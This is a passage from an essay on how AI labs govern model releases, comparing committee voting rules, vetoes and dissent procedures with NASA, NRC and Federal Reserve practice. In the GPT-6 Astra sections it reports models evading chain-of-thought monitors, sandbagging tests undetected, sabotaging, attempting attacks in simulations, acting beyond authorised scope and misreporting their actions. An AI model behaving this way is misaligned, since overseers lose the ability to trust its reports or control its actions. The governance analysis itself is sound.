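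Real advisers don't make such calculations, but they often think something similar, such as "Four good people have looked at this, so who am I to stop it?" They may be more willing to voice a doubt if one objection can't stop the launch.

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Groups of three or six people had to decide which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. One jar held seven red balls and three blue, and the other held three red and seven blue. Each person privately saw one ball from the chosen jar and then voted. When one answer required unanimity, people whose ball suggested the other answer still voted for the unanimity answer more than a third of the time in groups of three, and nearly half the time in groups of six. The theory predicted roughly this behavior for individuals.

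The theory was less accurate in predicting the groups' decisions. Groups made the error equivalent to convicting an innocent person less often under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer expected. People vote somewhat erratically, and under unanimity one stray vote is enough to block. So a company that cares only about avoiding unsafe releases has some experimental support for requiring unanimity, although it would also block more safe releases.

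Discussion also weakens the effect. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) argues that jurors who want the same thing have good reason to share their evidence before they vote, so that each can vote based on everything the group knows. In the experiment, people mostly revealed their ball honestly when they could take a straw poll first. Release committees talk before deciding, so the strategic problem should be smaller for them than in the worked example. It returns if members want different things, for instance because some are responsible for the launch and others for safety, since each side then has a reason to slant its evidence.

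### Why a committee may hide its disagreements

Experts also care about looking competent. In *On Committees of Experts* (2007), Bauke Visser and Otto Swank modelled a committee whose members want outsiders to think they are well informed. Well-informed people tend to reach the same conclusion, so open disagreement is a sign that at least one member is wrong. The members therefore argue in private and then present a united front.

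If the model is right, a decision-maker who hears that the committee was unanimous learns little about what its members thought. A board of directors may be in an even worse position because it also has a reputation to protect. A release committee can hide a split vote by reporting only one recommendation, whereas the FDA's panels can't easily do so because the agency publishes each member's vote.

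Visser and Swank found that concern for reputation also distorts the decision. If outsiders think a project looks unpromising, approving it suggests that the committee knows something they don't, so the unconventional choice becomes more attractive. At a company that releases nearly everything, this could make advisers slightly too keen to hold a model back. In Visser and Swank's model, members also distort their information when their preferences differ considerably from those of the member whose vote is decisive. A cautious adviser who knows that the chair wants to launch may therefore overstate her evidence. A chair who expects this will discount what she says, and her exaggeration makes the next objector harder to believe.

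Visser and Swank derived their results mathematically, and nobody has tested them on a release committee. But advisers need an agreed text to present a united front, so a company can easily reduce the temptation to do so by sending each adviser's signed judgment to the decider separately.

### The case for one accountable decider

A vote gives the biosecurity adviser's objection to the biology tests the same weight as a cybersecurity expert's. A single decider can give it more weight because the adviser knows the subject, ask her what would change her mind, and order the two-week study. If her reasons are poor, the decider can set them aside even if two colleagues have copied her objection. With good information and the right incentives, one person can therefore make better decisions than any rule based on a fixed number of objections.

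Responsibility is also clearer when a chief executive signs a release against advice than when a committee approves it by majority vote, because committee members can blame each other for a bad decision. In 2006, for example, NASA's administrator publicly took responsibility for launching a space shuttle over the objections of two senior officials.

OpenAI's rule that its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) cannot "filibuster" follows from the view that someone who is responsible for a decision should not have to wait indefinitely for advice.

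This arrangement is weak because the decider's judgment may depend on something other than the evidence. Suppose the committee of five recommends holding a model whenever two experts object, but the chief executive rejects one in four of these recommendations for reasons unrelated to safety. The company then blocks 68.5 per cent of unsafe models, about the same as under majority rule, but it also blocks 6.1 per cent of safe ones, about seven times as many as under majority rule. Such overrides are therefore worse than requiring a third objection, as majority rule does. An override improves decisions only if the decider knows something the committee doesn't or has weighed the consequences better.

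At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had to be willing to slow down "when our confidence in safety is not sufficient", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. If the chief executive alone decides whether to release a model, only that person's confidence counts, and a chief executive who feels sure can release it even if several advisers have doubts.

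### The case for a veto

Giving one expert a veto is a poor rule if that expert is no better than the others. In the example with five equally good experts, one of them acting alone would block 60 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. The two-objection rule would block more of the unsafe models and fewer of the safe ones.

The comparison changes if only one member can recognise the danger. Suppose a model is biologically dangerous and the biosecurity adviser objects to such models with probability 0.9. The other four members can't judge the biology and object with probability 0.1 whether or not the model is safe. A majority rule would then stop only about 5 per cent of the dangerous models, and a two-objection rule about 31 per cent. Giving the adviser a veto would stop 90 per cent, but it would also block 10 per cent of safe models if she objects to those as often as the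 others do.

If each of five specialists has a veto in her own field and independently objects to one safe model in ten by mistake, the company blocks 41 per cent of safe models. This is a reason to grant very few vetoes, mainly in fields where the harm would be irreversible and colleagues can't check the specialist's judgment.

A veto also protects against a decider who gains from the launch. It gives the decider a reason to consult the specialist early, when plans are still easy to change. But the specialist's incentives are biased too. The public may blame her for an accident but will rarely notice the benefits lost to a delay, which encourages her to block too much. She also has a reason to block too little, because her employer sees the losses from every delay and can replace her. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, whose approval appears to be necessary for a Risk Report, may face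 more pressure to approve than to block.

American rules on medical research offer an approach that few companies seem to have considered. An institutional review board has to approve most federally funded research on people, normally by majority vote. Under section 46.112 of the federal regulations on human subjects (45 CFR 46), officials of the university or hospital may reject a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it hasn't. If a release committee had this power, the chief executive could still hold back any model, but could not launch one that the committee had refused to approve.

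A company that finds this too strict could let an objection delay a release without blocking it. One objection could delay the release by two weeks for a test that the objector specifies, after which the chief executive would decide. Two objections could send the decision to the board. With the five independent experts, 41 per cent of safe models would wait two weeks, an average of 0.8 weeks per safe model, and 8.1 per cent would go to the board. The biosecurity adviser would get her laboratory study without having to persuade anyone, but she could not use the same objection to stop the launch indefinitely.

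### Aducanumab and the change of question

The FDA's approval of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, shows how a decision-maker can override a panel by changing the question after the vote. The manufacturer, Biogen, stopped two large trials of the drug in March 2019 because they seemed certain to fail. A later analysis suggested that patients on a high dose declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other.

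When the FDA's panel met on 6 November 2020, the agency's clinical reviewers supported the drug, but its statistical reviewer did not. The panel voted on whether it was reasonable, given the other evidence, to treat the successful trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021 on different grounds. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it changes a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The measurement was the amount of amyloid plaque in the brain, which the drug clearly reduced. The panel had never voted on whether plaque predicted a benefit, and agency staff had told the panel they were not using plaque for this purpose. Three panel members resigned in protest.

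A congressional investigation reported in December 2022 that the FDA had considered Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab for ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to the accelerated procedure within about three weeks. It also criticised the agency for working unusually closely with Biogen during the review.

The FDA had the legal right to disagree with its advisers, and it explained its reasoning in public. Its scientific judgment was also plausible, since lecanemab, a later plaque-removing drug, modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial. But Biogen abandoned aducanumab in 2024 without confirming that it helped patients, so the panel's doubts about the drug were never resolved.

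The main problem was procedural. After the panel rejected one argument for approval, the agency relied on another that the panel, the people best able to criticise it, had not discussed. A release committee could face the same problem if its advisers conclude that a model's safeguards are too weak and the chief executive then releases the model anyway, arguing that competitors' models are just as dangerous. A company can prevent this by sending the case back to the committee whenever the reason for release changes, even if the advisers get only two days to reply. The chief executive may still overrule them, but only after hearing their objections to the argument actually used.

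### Releases that bypassed the Deployment Safety Board

Advice can be overridden only if someone has asked for it. Around the time of GPT-4, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before their public release. Three disputes about the board concern whether it had approved a release or whether its approval was required.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that the joint board had not approved the tests. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After the newspaper published the story, the company confirmed that some tests had used an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

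The journalist Keach Hagey describes the other two disputes in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. By her account, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one. Hagey also reports that the directors learned of the Indian tests by chance, when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting where nobody had mentioned the tests.

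The last dispute was about GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of GPT-4 released in 2023. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had said the model did not need the joint board's review. Murati asked OpenAI's top lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got that impression. A misunderstanding is possible, and Hagey's account relies partly on people who had fallen out with Altman.

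None of the rules in the table can stop a release that the committee never sees. If one unsafe model in ten bypasses the committee, the two-objection rule blocks 82 per cent of unsafe models instead of 91. The real loss could be larger, because people are most tempted to skip a review when they are in a hurry or expect trouble. Toner and Murati both found the discrepancies by checking what they had heard against another source. It would be safer to let the committee decide which releases are exempt, and to make the launch technically impossible until the engineers in charge have the committee's signed recommendation, even if it is negative. This would stop anyone from skipping the review by mistake or by claiming that somebody else had waived it.

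### How OpenAI decided to release GPT-6 Astra

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities under its published rules. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level but that the safeguards were sufficient for a release. In a set of tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations that tempted the models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving their task, Sol attempted an attack 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI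 began the release on 3 September, but at first planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

A reasonable expert could have objected to Astra's release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol because it had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to reveal anything incriminating there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI noted that these results came mostly from adversarial tests, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. An adviser might have answered that good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence when a model is better at hiding its reasoning. OpenAI did not mention in its announcements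 whether anyone made this argument.

The 2025 framework had not specified what safeguards a Critical model would need. In September OpenAI wrote that these safeguards had to address both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, but did not say who had adopted this standard or who had judged that Astra met it.

The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the closest thing OpenAI has to a body with a veto, can delay launches and could have stopped this one. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the SSC can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

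If OpenAI followed its usual procedure, its leaders briefed the SSC on Astra's safety tests, and the SSC allowed the release. The SSC may have decided by unanimous vote, by split vote or without a vote. In 2024 OpenAI said publicly that the SSC had reviewed the launch criteria and safety results for its model o1. Its August and September announcements about Astra contain no such statement and don't mention the SAG.

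The SSC had four members in September 2024, so it could have split two to two, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a rule for ties. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the SSC on 9 September 2026, six days after the release of Astra began. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is a director of the nonprofit, which controls the company, and a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported, less precisely, that he was joining both boards. Since the SSC is a committee of the nonprofit's board, his observer status at the company should not affect his vote on the SSC.

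Christiano may well dissent at some point. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also thinks the public should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The public can verify what OpenAI released, but not how the SSC's members voted.

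### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. The model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission and misreported its actions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had made the model more persistent on difficult tasks and had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. These reasons fit OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to treat deception and unreliability as possible grounds for blocking a launch.

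The decision seems to have caused a fairly short delay. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next version of Astra, on 17 November. If the model came out at about the same time, users waited between two and seven weeks longer than planned. OpenAI may still have lost customers because of the delay, but it was much closer to the biosecurity adviser's two-week study than to a permanent ban.

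Researchers at OpenAI raised concerns and the company held the model back, but this does not prove that its safety experts can stop a release. The company would have made the same announcement if the chief executive had agreed with them, a majority of the SAG had opposed the release, or the SSC had vetoed it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the "seemingly unilateral" decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. An outside regulator with a veto would remove the company's commercial interest from the final decision, though it would have to choose between the same two errors and would probably depend on the company for much of its evidence.

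OpenAI's announcements and the press reports on the two decisions leave several questions open:

- Did Altman make the final decisions himself, or did he delegate them?
- Did the SAG recommend releasing GPT-6 Astra, and did any member disagree?
- Did the SSC vote on either model?
- Did the decider follow the SAG's advice on GPT-6.1 Astra, or hold the model back against a recommendation to release it?
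- Did OpenAI keep using GPT-6.1 Astra internally? Jain described the bar for releasing a model to users as "extremely high", in a statement quoted in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, but that doesn't settle what the company allows its own staff to do with a model that falls short of it.

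## Recording a dissent and carrying it past the chair

OpenAI's published rules don't guarantee that a dissenting member of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) will have her opinion recorded, and they give her no way to take it past the chair. A company could fix this by recording the objection in her own words and letting her appeal to someone senior to the chair. NASA has had written rules on both for nearly two decades.

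### NASA's formal dissent procedure

NASA sets out its dissent procedure in section 3.4 of NPR 7120.5, the agency's requirements for managing space flight projects. When team members assess a decision, they can agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. The dispute can be about anything from engineering to accounting.

NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement that the dissenter considers important enough for higher management to review promptly. An older NASA presentation, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, gives examples of disagreements that don't qualify, such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it."

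Once somebody raises a formal dissent, the procedure has four steps:

1. The two sides write up the dispute together. They list the facts they agree on, each side's position with its reasons and consequences, and their recommendations. A representative of each view must approve the document.
2. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. In urgent cases they can present the same material orally and write it up afterwards.
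3. Management records its decision and gives it to the dissenter and the managers who received notice. The decision becomes part of the project's record.
4. A dissenter who is unhappy with the process or the outcome can appeal to the next level, and if necessary all the way to NASA's administrator.

Writing the document together forces the two sides to find out what they disagree about. The biosecurity adviser and the head of testing might agree that the biology tests measured textbook knowledge and that nobody has run a laboratory study. If they disagree only about whether the release should wait for one, the decider doesn't have to work out who is right about biology. But the head of testing has to approve the text, and could delay it or argue over every word. A release committee could let the adviser send her own version if the two haven't agreed within a day.

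Notifying two levels of management makes it harder for one manager to bury a dispute, as managers did the night before the Challenger launch. In an AI company where the chief executive decides on releases, the second level above the committee would be the board.

NASA also has Technical Authorities for engineering, safety and health, whose funding doesn't come from the projects they check. A project can't accept a remaining safety risk until these authorities formally agree. If people's safety is at stake, the people taking the risk, such as astronauts, must also consent. A release committee can't ask the public for consent, so it has more reason to be careful about accepting a risk on the public's behalf.

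When a Technical Authority and a project manager cannot agree, they take the dispute up through the same levels. NASA wants them to settle it "whenever possible" before the project acts, but the manager may proceed at risk in the meantime and must inform the next level. Proceeding at risk is sensible for design work, which the manager can stop or redo, but it would be a serious loophole for a release that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights. A company that copies the procedure should let staff continue preparing the launch during an appeal, but not release the model.

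Anyone who borrows NASA's wording should check for a newer edition. The text above comes from an interim edition of December 2024. NASA listed the full 2021 edition as valid until 3 August 2026, and a successor was awaiting approval. According to NASA's online library, the agency had paused nearly all revisions by late July, and earlier directives remained in effect.

### The two "no-go" votes on Discovery

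NASA's best-known recorded dissent came in June 2006, before the space shuttle Discovery's STS-121 flight. Engineers worried that the ice-frost ramps, pieces of foam on the external tank, could break off and hit the shuttle, as foam had hit Columbia. According to Spaceflight Now, STS-121 would be the first shuttle flight with a system that NASA formally classified as an unacceptable risk.

Bryan O'Connor, NASA's safety chief, and Christopher Scolese, its chief engineer, both voted "no-go" at the flight readiness review because they wanted NASA to redesign the ramps first. Michael Griffin, the administrator, decided to launch anyway, and neither man tried to reverse the decision.

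They explained why in handwritten notes on the flight readiness certificate, which Harwood (2006) describes in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*. Foam might destroy the shuttle, but the crew of a damaged shuttle could wait for rescue on the International Space Station. In a joint statement NASA (2006) published, they added that they had openly discussed their position at the review, so Griffin already knew it. He was also the person who hears final appeals under today's procedure, so they had nobody left in the agency to appeal to.

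Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely, which doesn't prove the two officials were wrong about the ramps. Scolese later signed the 2007 edition of NPR 7120.5, which took effect eight months after the flight (NASA, 2007).

Unlike a bare vote, the notes recorded an objection together with the condition on which the objector could accept being overruled. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reports that this condition included a rescue flight to bring the astronauts home. If NASA had lost the ability to launch one, anyone reading the certificate could have seen that the two men's acceptance no longer held. An AI adviser could similarly write that she opposes a release but won't appeal, because the model will run only on the company's servers. If the company later wanted to publish the weights, it could not claim that she had accepted that risk.

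The certificate understated the opposition, however. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reported that a propulsion engineering group from three NASA centres had also called the risk unacceptable. The group wrote that a "catastrophic outcome could easily happen in the life of the program". A review panel had also objected to flying with the ramps as they were. These objections came up at the readiness review, but anyone counting only the two prominent "no-go" votes would have missed them.

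#### Starliner

NASA has a formal procedure for dissent, but its handling of Boeing's Starliner spacecraft has raised doubts about how easily its experts can dissent. Some of Starliner's thrusters failed as it carried two astronauts to the space station in June 2024, and NASA eventually brought the spacecraft back without the astronauts. NASA released an investigation report in February 2026. The agency now classes the flight as a type A mishap, the same category as the Challenger and Columbia accidents, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026).

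Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, was more troubled by "decision making and leadership" in the Starliner failure than by the hardware, Aerospace America reported. Michael Roberto, who had studied the Columbia accident with two colleagues, found that NASA's culture and team dynamics had made it difficult for technical experts to dissent or share bad news. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (2026), Roberto wrote that many of the same challenges seemed to have led to Starliner's problems.

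These judgments about NASA's leadership and culture don't establish whether the formal procedure failed. That depends on whether anyone raised a formal dissent about Starliner, how far it went and how management replied. If experts had serious doubts but raised no formal dissent, a better dissent form would not have helped much.

### Objections before and after a decision at the NRC

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, has long had one procedure for dissent from documents it is still drafting and another for dissent from positions it has already adopted. Before the agency issues a document, staff and managers sign to show they concur. Under the non-concurrence process, an employee who disagrees with the draft can refuse to concur and give her reasons in writing. The NRC intends the process to raise differing views early.

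An employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can file a differing professional opinion (DPO) to challenge an established staff view, a management decision or an agency practice (NRC, 2015). A small panel normally reviews the opinion before a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal. Under another edition of the NRC's directive, employees keep their separate right to take safety concerns to the inspector general or Congress, whether or not they file a DPO.

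The biosecurity adviser might need both procedures. Her objection to releasing this model has to be heard before the launch. Her more general complaint, that the company's standard biology tests are too easy, applies to earlier and later releases as well. If she can raise it only in the week before a launch, the committee will probably postpone the question each time.

Figures on the use of the DPO procedure are old. The NRC (2014) counted 28 opinions since 2004, or two to three a year at an agency with several thousand employees. It had decided 24 of them, and one had been withdrawn. In a survey, 15 per cent of employees said they would be unwilling to use the procedure. The NRC found that encouraging because few people had direct experience of it, but the unwilling employees might include some with the most serious objections.

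The agency did not report how many of the 24 decisions changed anything, so it is unclear whether the procedure corrects mistakes or only produces careful rejections. In *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process*, the NRC Office of the Inspector General called non-concurrence a valuable tool that the agency generally used as intended, though with room for improvement. That finding doesn't show how often the objectors were right. *Stifling Dissent*, POGO's review of dissent channels across the US government, found few public cases in which a channel had led officials to change or seriously reconsider a policy. Successful dissents may get less publicity than failed ones, but agencies could show how often dissent changes decisions by publishing the outcomes.

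The procedure can also be slow. NRC's *DPO-2008-001* (2010) concerned how the agency proposed to close a long-running safety issue. The case number dates it to 2008, some of the memos on the case and its appeal are from the summer of 2009, and the NRC released the file in June 2010. An AI company may launch several models in that time.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommended handling cases faster, finding ways to settle them without escalation, and scaling responses to the safety significance of the issue. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* describes how the NRC has since revised the program, which includes both procedures, to reduce the time each case takes. The revision is part of a wider effort to license reactors more efficiently, so it would be worth checking whether it speeds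 up answers or just discourages objections.

POGO distinguishes channels that only report a dissent to leaders from those that investigate and resolve it. The American law on the Joint Chiefs (10 U.S.C. 151) creates a reporting channel, because it requires the chairman to forward a member's separate opinion but doesn't require anyone to rule on it. Reporting takes an hour, so a release committee can use it for objections to an imminent launch and keep full investigations for disputes about its standing tests and thresholds.

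### Disagreements that never became votes at the Federal Reserve

Even a complete voting record may leave out a lot of a committee's disagreement. Researchers can study this in the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates, because the Federal Reserve publishes its transcripts after about five years. They can compare what members said in private with how they voted. Twelve members vote, and the regional reserve bank presidents who have no vote at the time also join the discussion.

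In *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) studied meetings from 1989 to 1997, when Alan Greenspan was chair. Her corrected figures show that voting members voiced disagreement with his proposed interest rate 11.8 per cent of the time but cast dissenting votes only 7.5 per cent. The article originally gave 28 per cent for voiced disagreement, and its abstract still gives about 30 per cent, so accounts based on the original numbers greatly exaggerate the gap.

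The remaining gap is large. The percentages correspond to about 86 voiced disagreements and 55 dissenting votes. Even if every dissenting vote came from someone who had objected to the rate, more than a third of those objections did not become dissenting votes. The true share may be higher, because members could also dissent over the committee's "bias", its signal about where rates might go next.

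Meade suggests several reasons why members might object and then vote with the chair. They may dissent formally only when the disagreement is large, much as NASA reserves formal dissent for important cases. They may fear that frequent dissents would weaken the institution, or feel they should support the chair, who has to defend the decision in Congress. Some may be satisfied with having influenced a later meeting. A release committee's vote could be unanimous for any of these reasons, and only some of them are cause for concern.

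Members without a vote disagreed with Greenspan's proposed rate more often than voting members, 19.3 per cent of the time. Perhaps they felt freer to speak. But they were all regional bank presidents, while the voters included governors from Washington, so the two groups may have had different opinions. Someone checking a release committee's record should still ask invited specialists and test staff for their views, which would not appear in a vote.

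Judges have shown a similar gap. Meade cites a study by Epstein, Segal and Spaeth of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, which found dissent rates of 9 per cent in official decisions and 40 per cent in the justices' private conference votes.

The reasons for votes are worth recording as well as the votes. The University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) summarises research that coded thousands of justifications given by FOMC members. It found that members disagreed mainly because they had different beliefs about economic trade-offs, not because they had different goals or information. The votes alone would not have shown this. On a release committee, a record of each adviser's main reason would help the decider tell whether advisers disagree about test results or about acceptable risk.

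### What happened when members knew the transcripts would be public

Until 1993, FOMC members knew that staff taped their meetings but not that the Federal Reserve kept the transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed then decided to publish them after a delay. Because the committee and its job stayed the same, researchers have used the change to study how people deliberate when they know outsiders will eventually read what they say.

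In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that voting members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chair once their debates were published. This result needs some caution because it relies on the same kind of data that Meade later had to correct. Non-voters reportedly became more willing to disagree, which suggests that publication affects people differently.

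Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used computer analysis of the transcripts to look for two opposing effects of publicity. Members might prepare better because they want to look competent ("discipline"), but they might also avoid saying anything unusual ("conformity"). The researchers expected both effects to be strongest among newer members, who had more of a reputation to build, so they compared how newer and more experienced members changed.

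The researchers found both effects. Newer members brought more topics and figures to the discussion of the economy, but took less part in the debate about what to do and stayed closer to the chair's topics. The researchers also measured how much each member influenced what others talked about afterwards, and by that measure discipline seemed to outweigh conformity. But a member can influence a discussion without improving the decision, and a committee that depends on one specialist's warning may lose more from conformity than it gains from better preparation.

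Disagreement can also move out of the recorded meeting. Calomiris (2020) argues that FOMC members negotiate potentially embarrassing disagreements beforehand. He notes that regional bank presidents cast 72 of the 76 dissents between 1994 and 2013. Governors cast the other four, compared with 204 in the previous 37 years. Publication may have contributed, though the decline could have other causes. Governors have dissented more recently, including two in July 2025.

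Publishing votes doesn't always produce unanimity. Members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee dissented in about 17 per cent of votes in the years after mid-1998, according to Meade, more than twice the FOMC's rate, although both banks publish members' votes. The British committee holds members individually accountable, so a dissent there is less of a challenge to the chair.

#### Choosing who reads the record

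A release committee can keep a complete record, including names, for the decider and the board. It can publish less detailed information later.

The private record should include each adviser's final judgment, her main reason, any condition she set and the decider's answer. Each adviser should be able to correct her own entry. The board should receive the record before the launch. If it arrives only with the next quarterly papers, the board may learn from it why a mistake happened, but too late to prevent it.

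Private records have a weakness too. Company lawyers may worry that a court could order the company to hand over a written warning, and so encourage advisers to raise concerns by telephone. A rule requiring every adviser to submit a written judgment, whether or not she agrees, would make the lawyers' advice harder to follow.

The company could then publish yearly totals, including how many releases the committee reviewed, how many judgments opposed the recommendation, how many advisers appealed and how often the company changed its plans. Totals are safer than case summaries, which could identify a committee's only biologist. For disputes about a standing test, the company could publish the arguments after the case closes, as the NRC did with its 2008 file, if the objector agrees.

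### How to read an empty record

Suppose a release committee has five members and has reviewed twelve models without recording a dissent. Its members have had 60 chances to disagree. If each member independently disagreed with 10 per cent of releases, and the committee recorded every disagreement, the probability of an empty record would be 0.9^60, or about 0.2 per cent. If each disagreed with 3 per cent, the probability would be 0.97^60, or about 16 per cent.

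An empty record therefore rules out frequent, independent, fully recorded disagreement, but little else. The table also includes the opposite extreme, in which all five members always share one opinion, so the twelve releases offer only twelve separate chances for dissent.

| Recorded disagreement per member and release | Empty record, independent members | Empty record, members who always think alike |
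|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 89% |
| 3% | 16% | 69% |
| 5% | 5% | 54% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 28% |

The calculation covers only recorded disagreement, which may be much rarer than real disagreement. If members privately disagree with 10 per cent of releases but only one disagreement in five reaches the minutes, the recorded rate is 2 per cent, and the probability of an empty record is about 30 per cent. If members disagree with only 1 per cent of releases and every disagreement is recorded, the probability is 55 per cent. Empty minutes are therefore less than twice as likely from a committee that rarely disagrees as from one that leaves most of its dissent unrecorded.

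Private judgments make the two cases much easier to tell apart. If an outsider had collected a confidential form from each member before every decision, the committee that loses its dissent would have produced about six disagreements in 60 forms, while the harmonious committee would have produced fewer than one. This only works if members trust the person who collects the forms.

The FOMC's members also submit economic forecasts, and *Disagreement at the FOMC* found that these suggested more disagreement than the voting record did. A release committee could compare its minutes with the probabilities that advisers wrote down before the meeting. An adviser who put the risk at ten times the company's limit but is recorded as supporting the release may have learned something in the discussion, and should be able to explain what it was.

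A record with no dissents can also have a good explanation. Perhaps the biosecurity adviser objected, the company ran the laboratory study, and she then supported the release. The record of the final vote would be the same as if she had never objected. An auditor should therefore compare early and final versions of the release plan and look for tests, delays or safeguards added after an objection. A committee with no dissents or plan changes over twelve releases deserves more suspicion than one that often changes its plans.

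A simpler check is for the auditor to pick a disagreement found in e-mails or interviews and see whether it appears in the minutes. The auditor can also ask staff, as the NRC did, whether they know how to file a dissent and would be willing to. NASA's centres must keep a list of formal dissents and their status, according to an unofficial copy of a memo by NASA (2020). Such a list makes unanswered objections easy to spot.

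### Applying the checks to AI companies

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how many of its advisers opposed each release. The calculation above can't be applied to these unpublished counts, because neither company has claimed that nobody dissented. The first question for either company is whether it counts dissents.

OpenAI's own accounts show that some people there disagree with releases. Expert testers had misgivings about the GPT-4o update in 2025, and researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. If OpenAI later reported no dissents for those years, it might be counting only formal objections by SAG members, who may not have been the people with doubts. An outsider would need to know who was entitled to dissent before concluding anything from the number.

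Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest published example of a final record that left out people's first opinions. The result was unanimous, but it didn't show that five of the 16 employees had changed their answers. METR learned of the changes because it could ask for more than the final count.

The directors of both companies can run these checks better than outsiders can. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the internal feedback on each Risk Report, so they can compare it with the published text and ask what happened to each objection. They should also ask which experts the company didn't consult, since the file won't include those experts' views. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, so for the next major release it could ask for each SAG member's judgment in her own words and compare the answers with the chair's recommendation.

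## What happens to people who dissent

A signed objection also lets the chief executive see which adviser opposed the launch. The chief executive may soon decide whether that adviser keeps her seat, how much she earns and which documents she sees. She knows this when she writes the objection, so even good meeting rules can't guarantee that she will be frank.

### Appointment, renewal, pay and access

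When a company's leadership controls renewals, as it does on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), dissent can decline even if no member is afraid to disagree. Suppose half the people qualified to serve are frank and the other half tend to go along with the chair. Each year the chief executive renews 95 per cent of the agreeable members but only 70 per cent of the frank ones, and fills the vacancies at random from the same pool. If half the members are frank at the start, an average of 28 per cent will be frank after five years, and about 14 per cent in the long run.

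A chief executive could drop a committee's frank members while sincerely believing that they were the weaker ones. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), Ethan Burris found that managers gave lower performance ratings to employees who challenged existing practices than to those who spoke up in support of them.

Pay gives an adviser a more direct reason to keep quiet. AI researchers often receive much of their pay in shares that become theirs only if they stay for several years. If an adviser has $3 million in shares she has yet to receive, and objecting raises her chance of losing her job by one percentage point, the objection costs her $30,000 on average. Most of the benefit of stopping a dangerous release goes to other people, who will never know she objected.

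A company can also keep an adviser on the committee but withhold information from her. If it removes her from the channel where testers post raw results, she can still object, but with less evidence. She would find it hard to prove that this was a punishment, because companies often restrict access for security reasons.

A three-year term that the company can't renew and only the board can end early would remove a safety expert's incentive to please the chief executive in order to be reappointed. It wouldn't protect her ordinary job at the company, which she probably wants to keep after the term ends.

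### Research on employee silence

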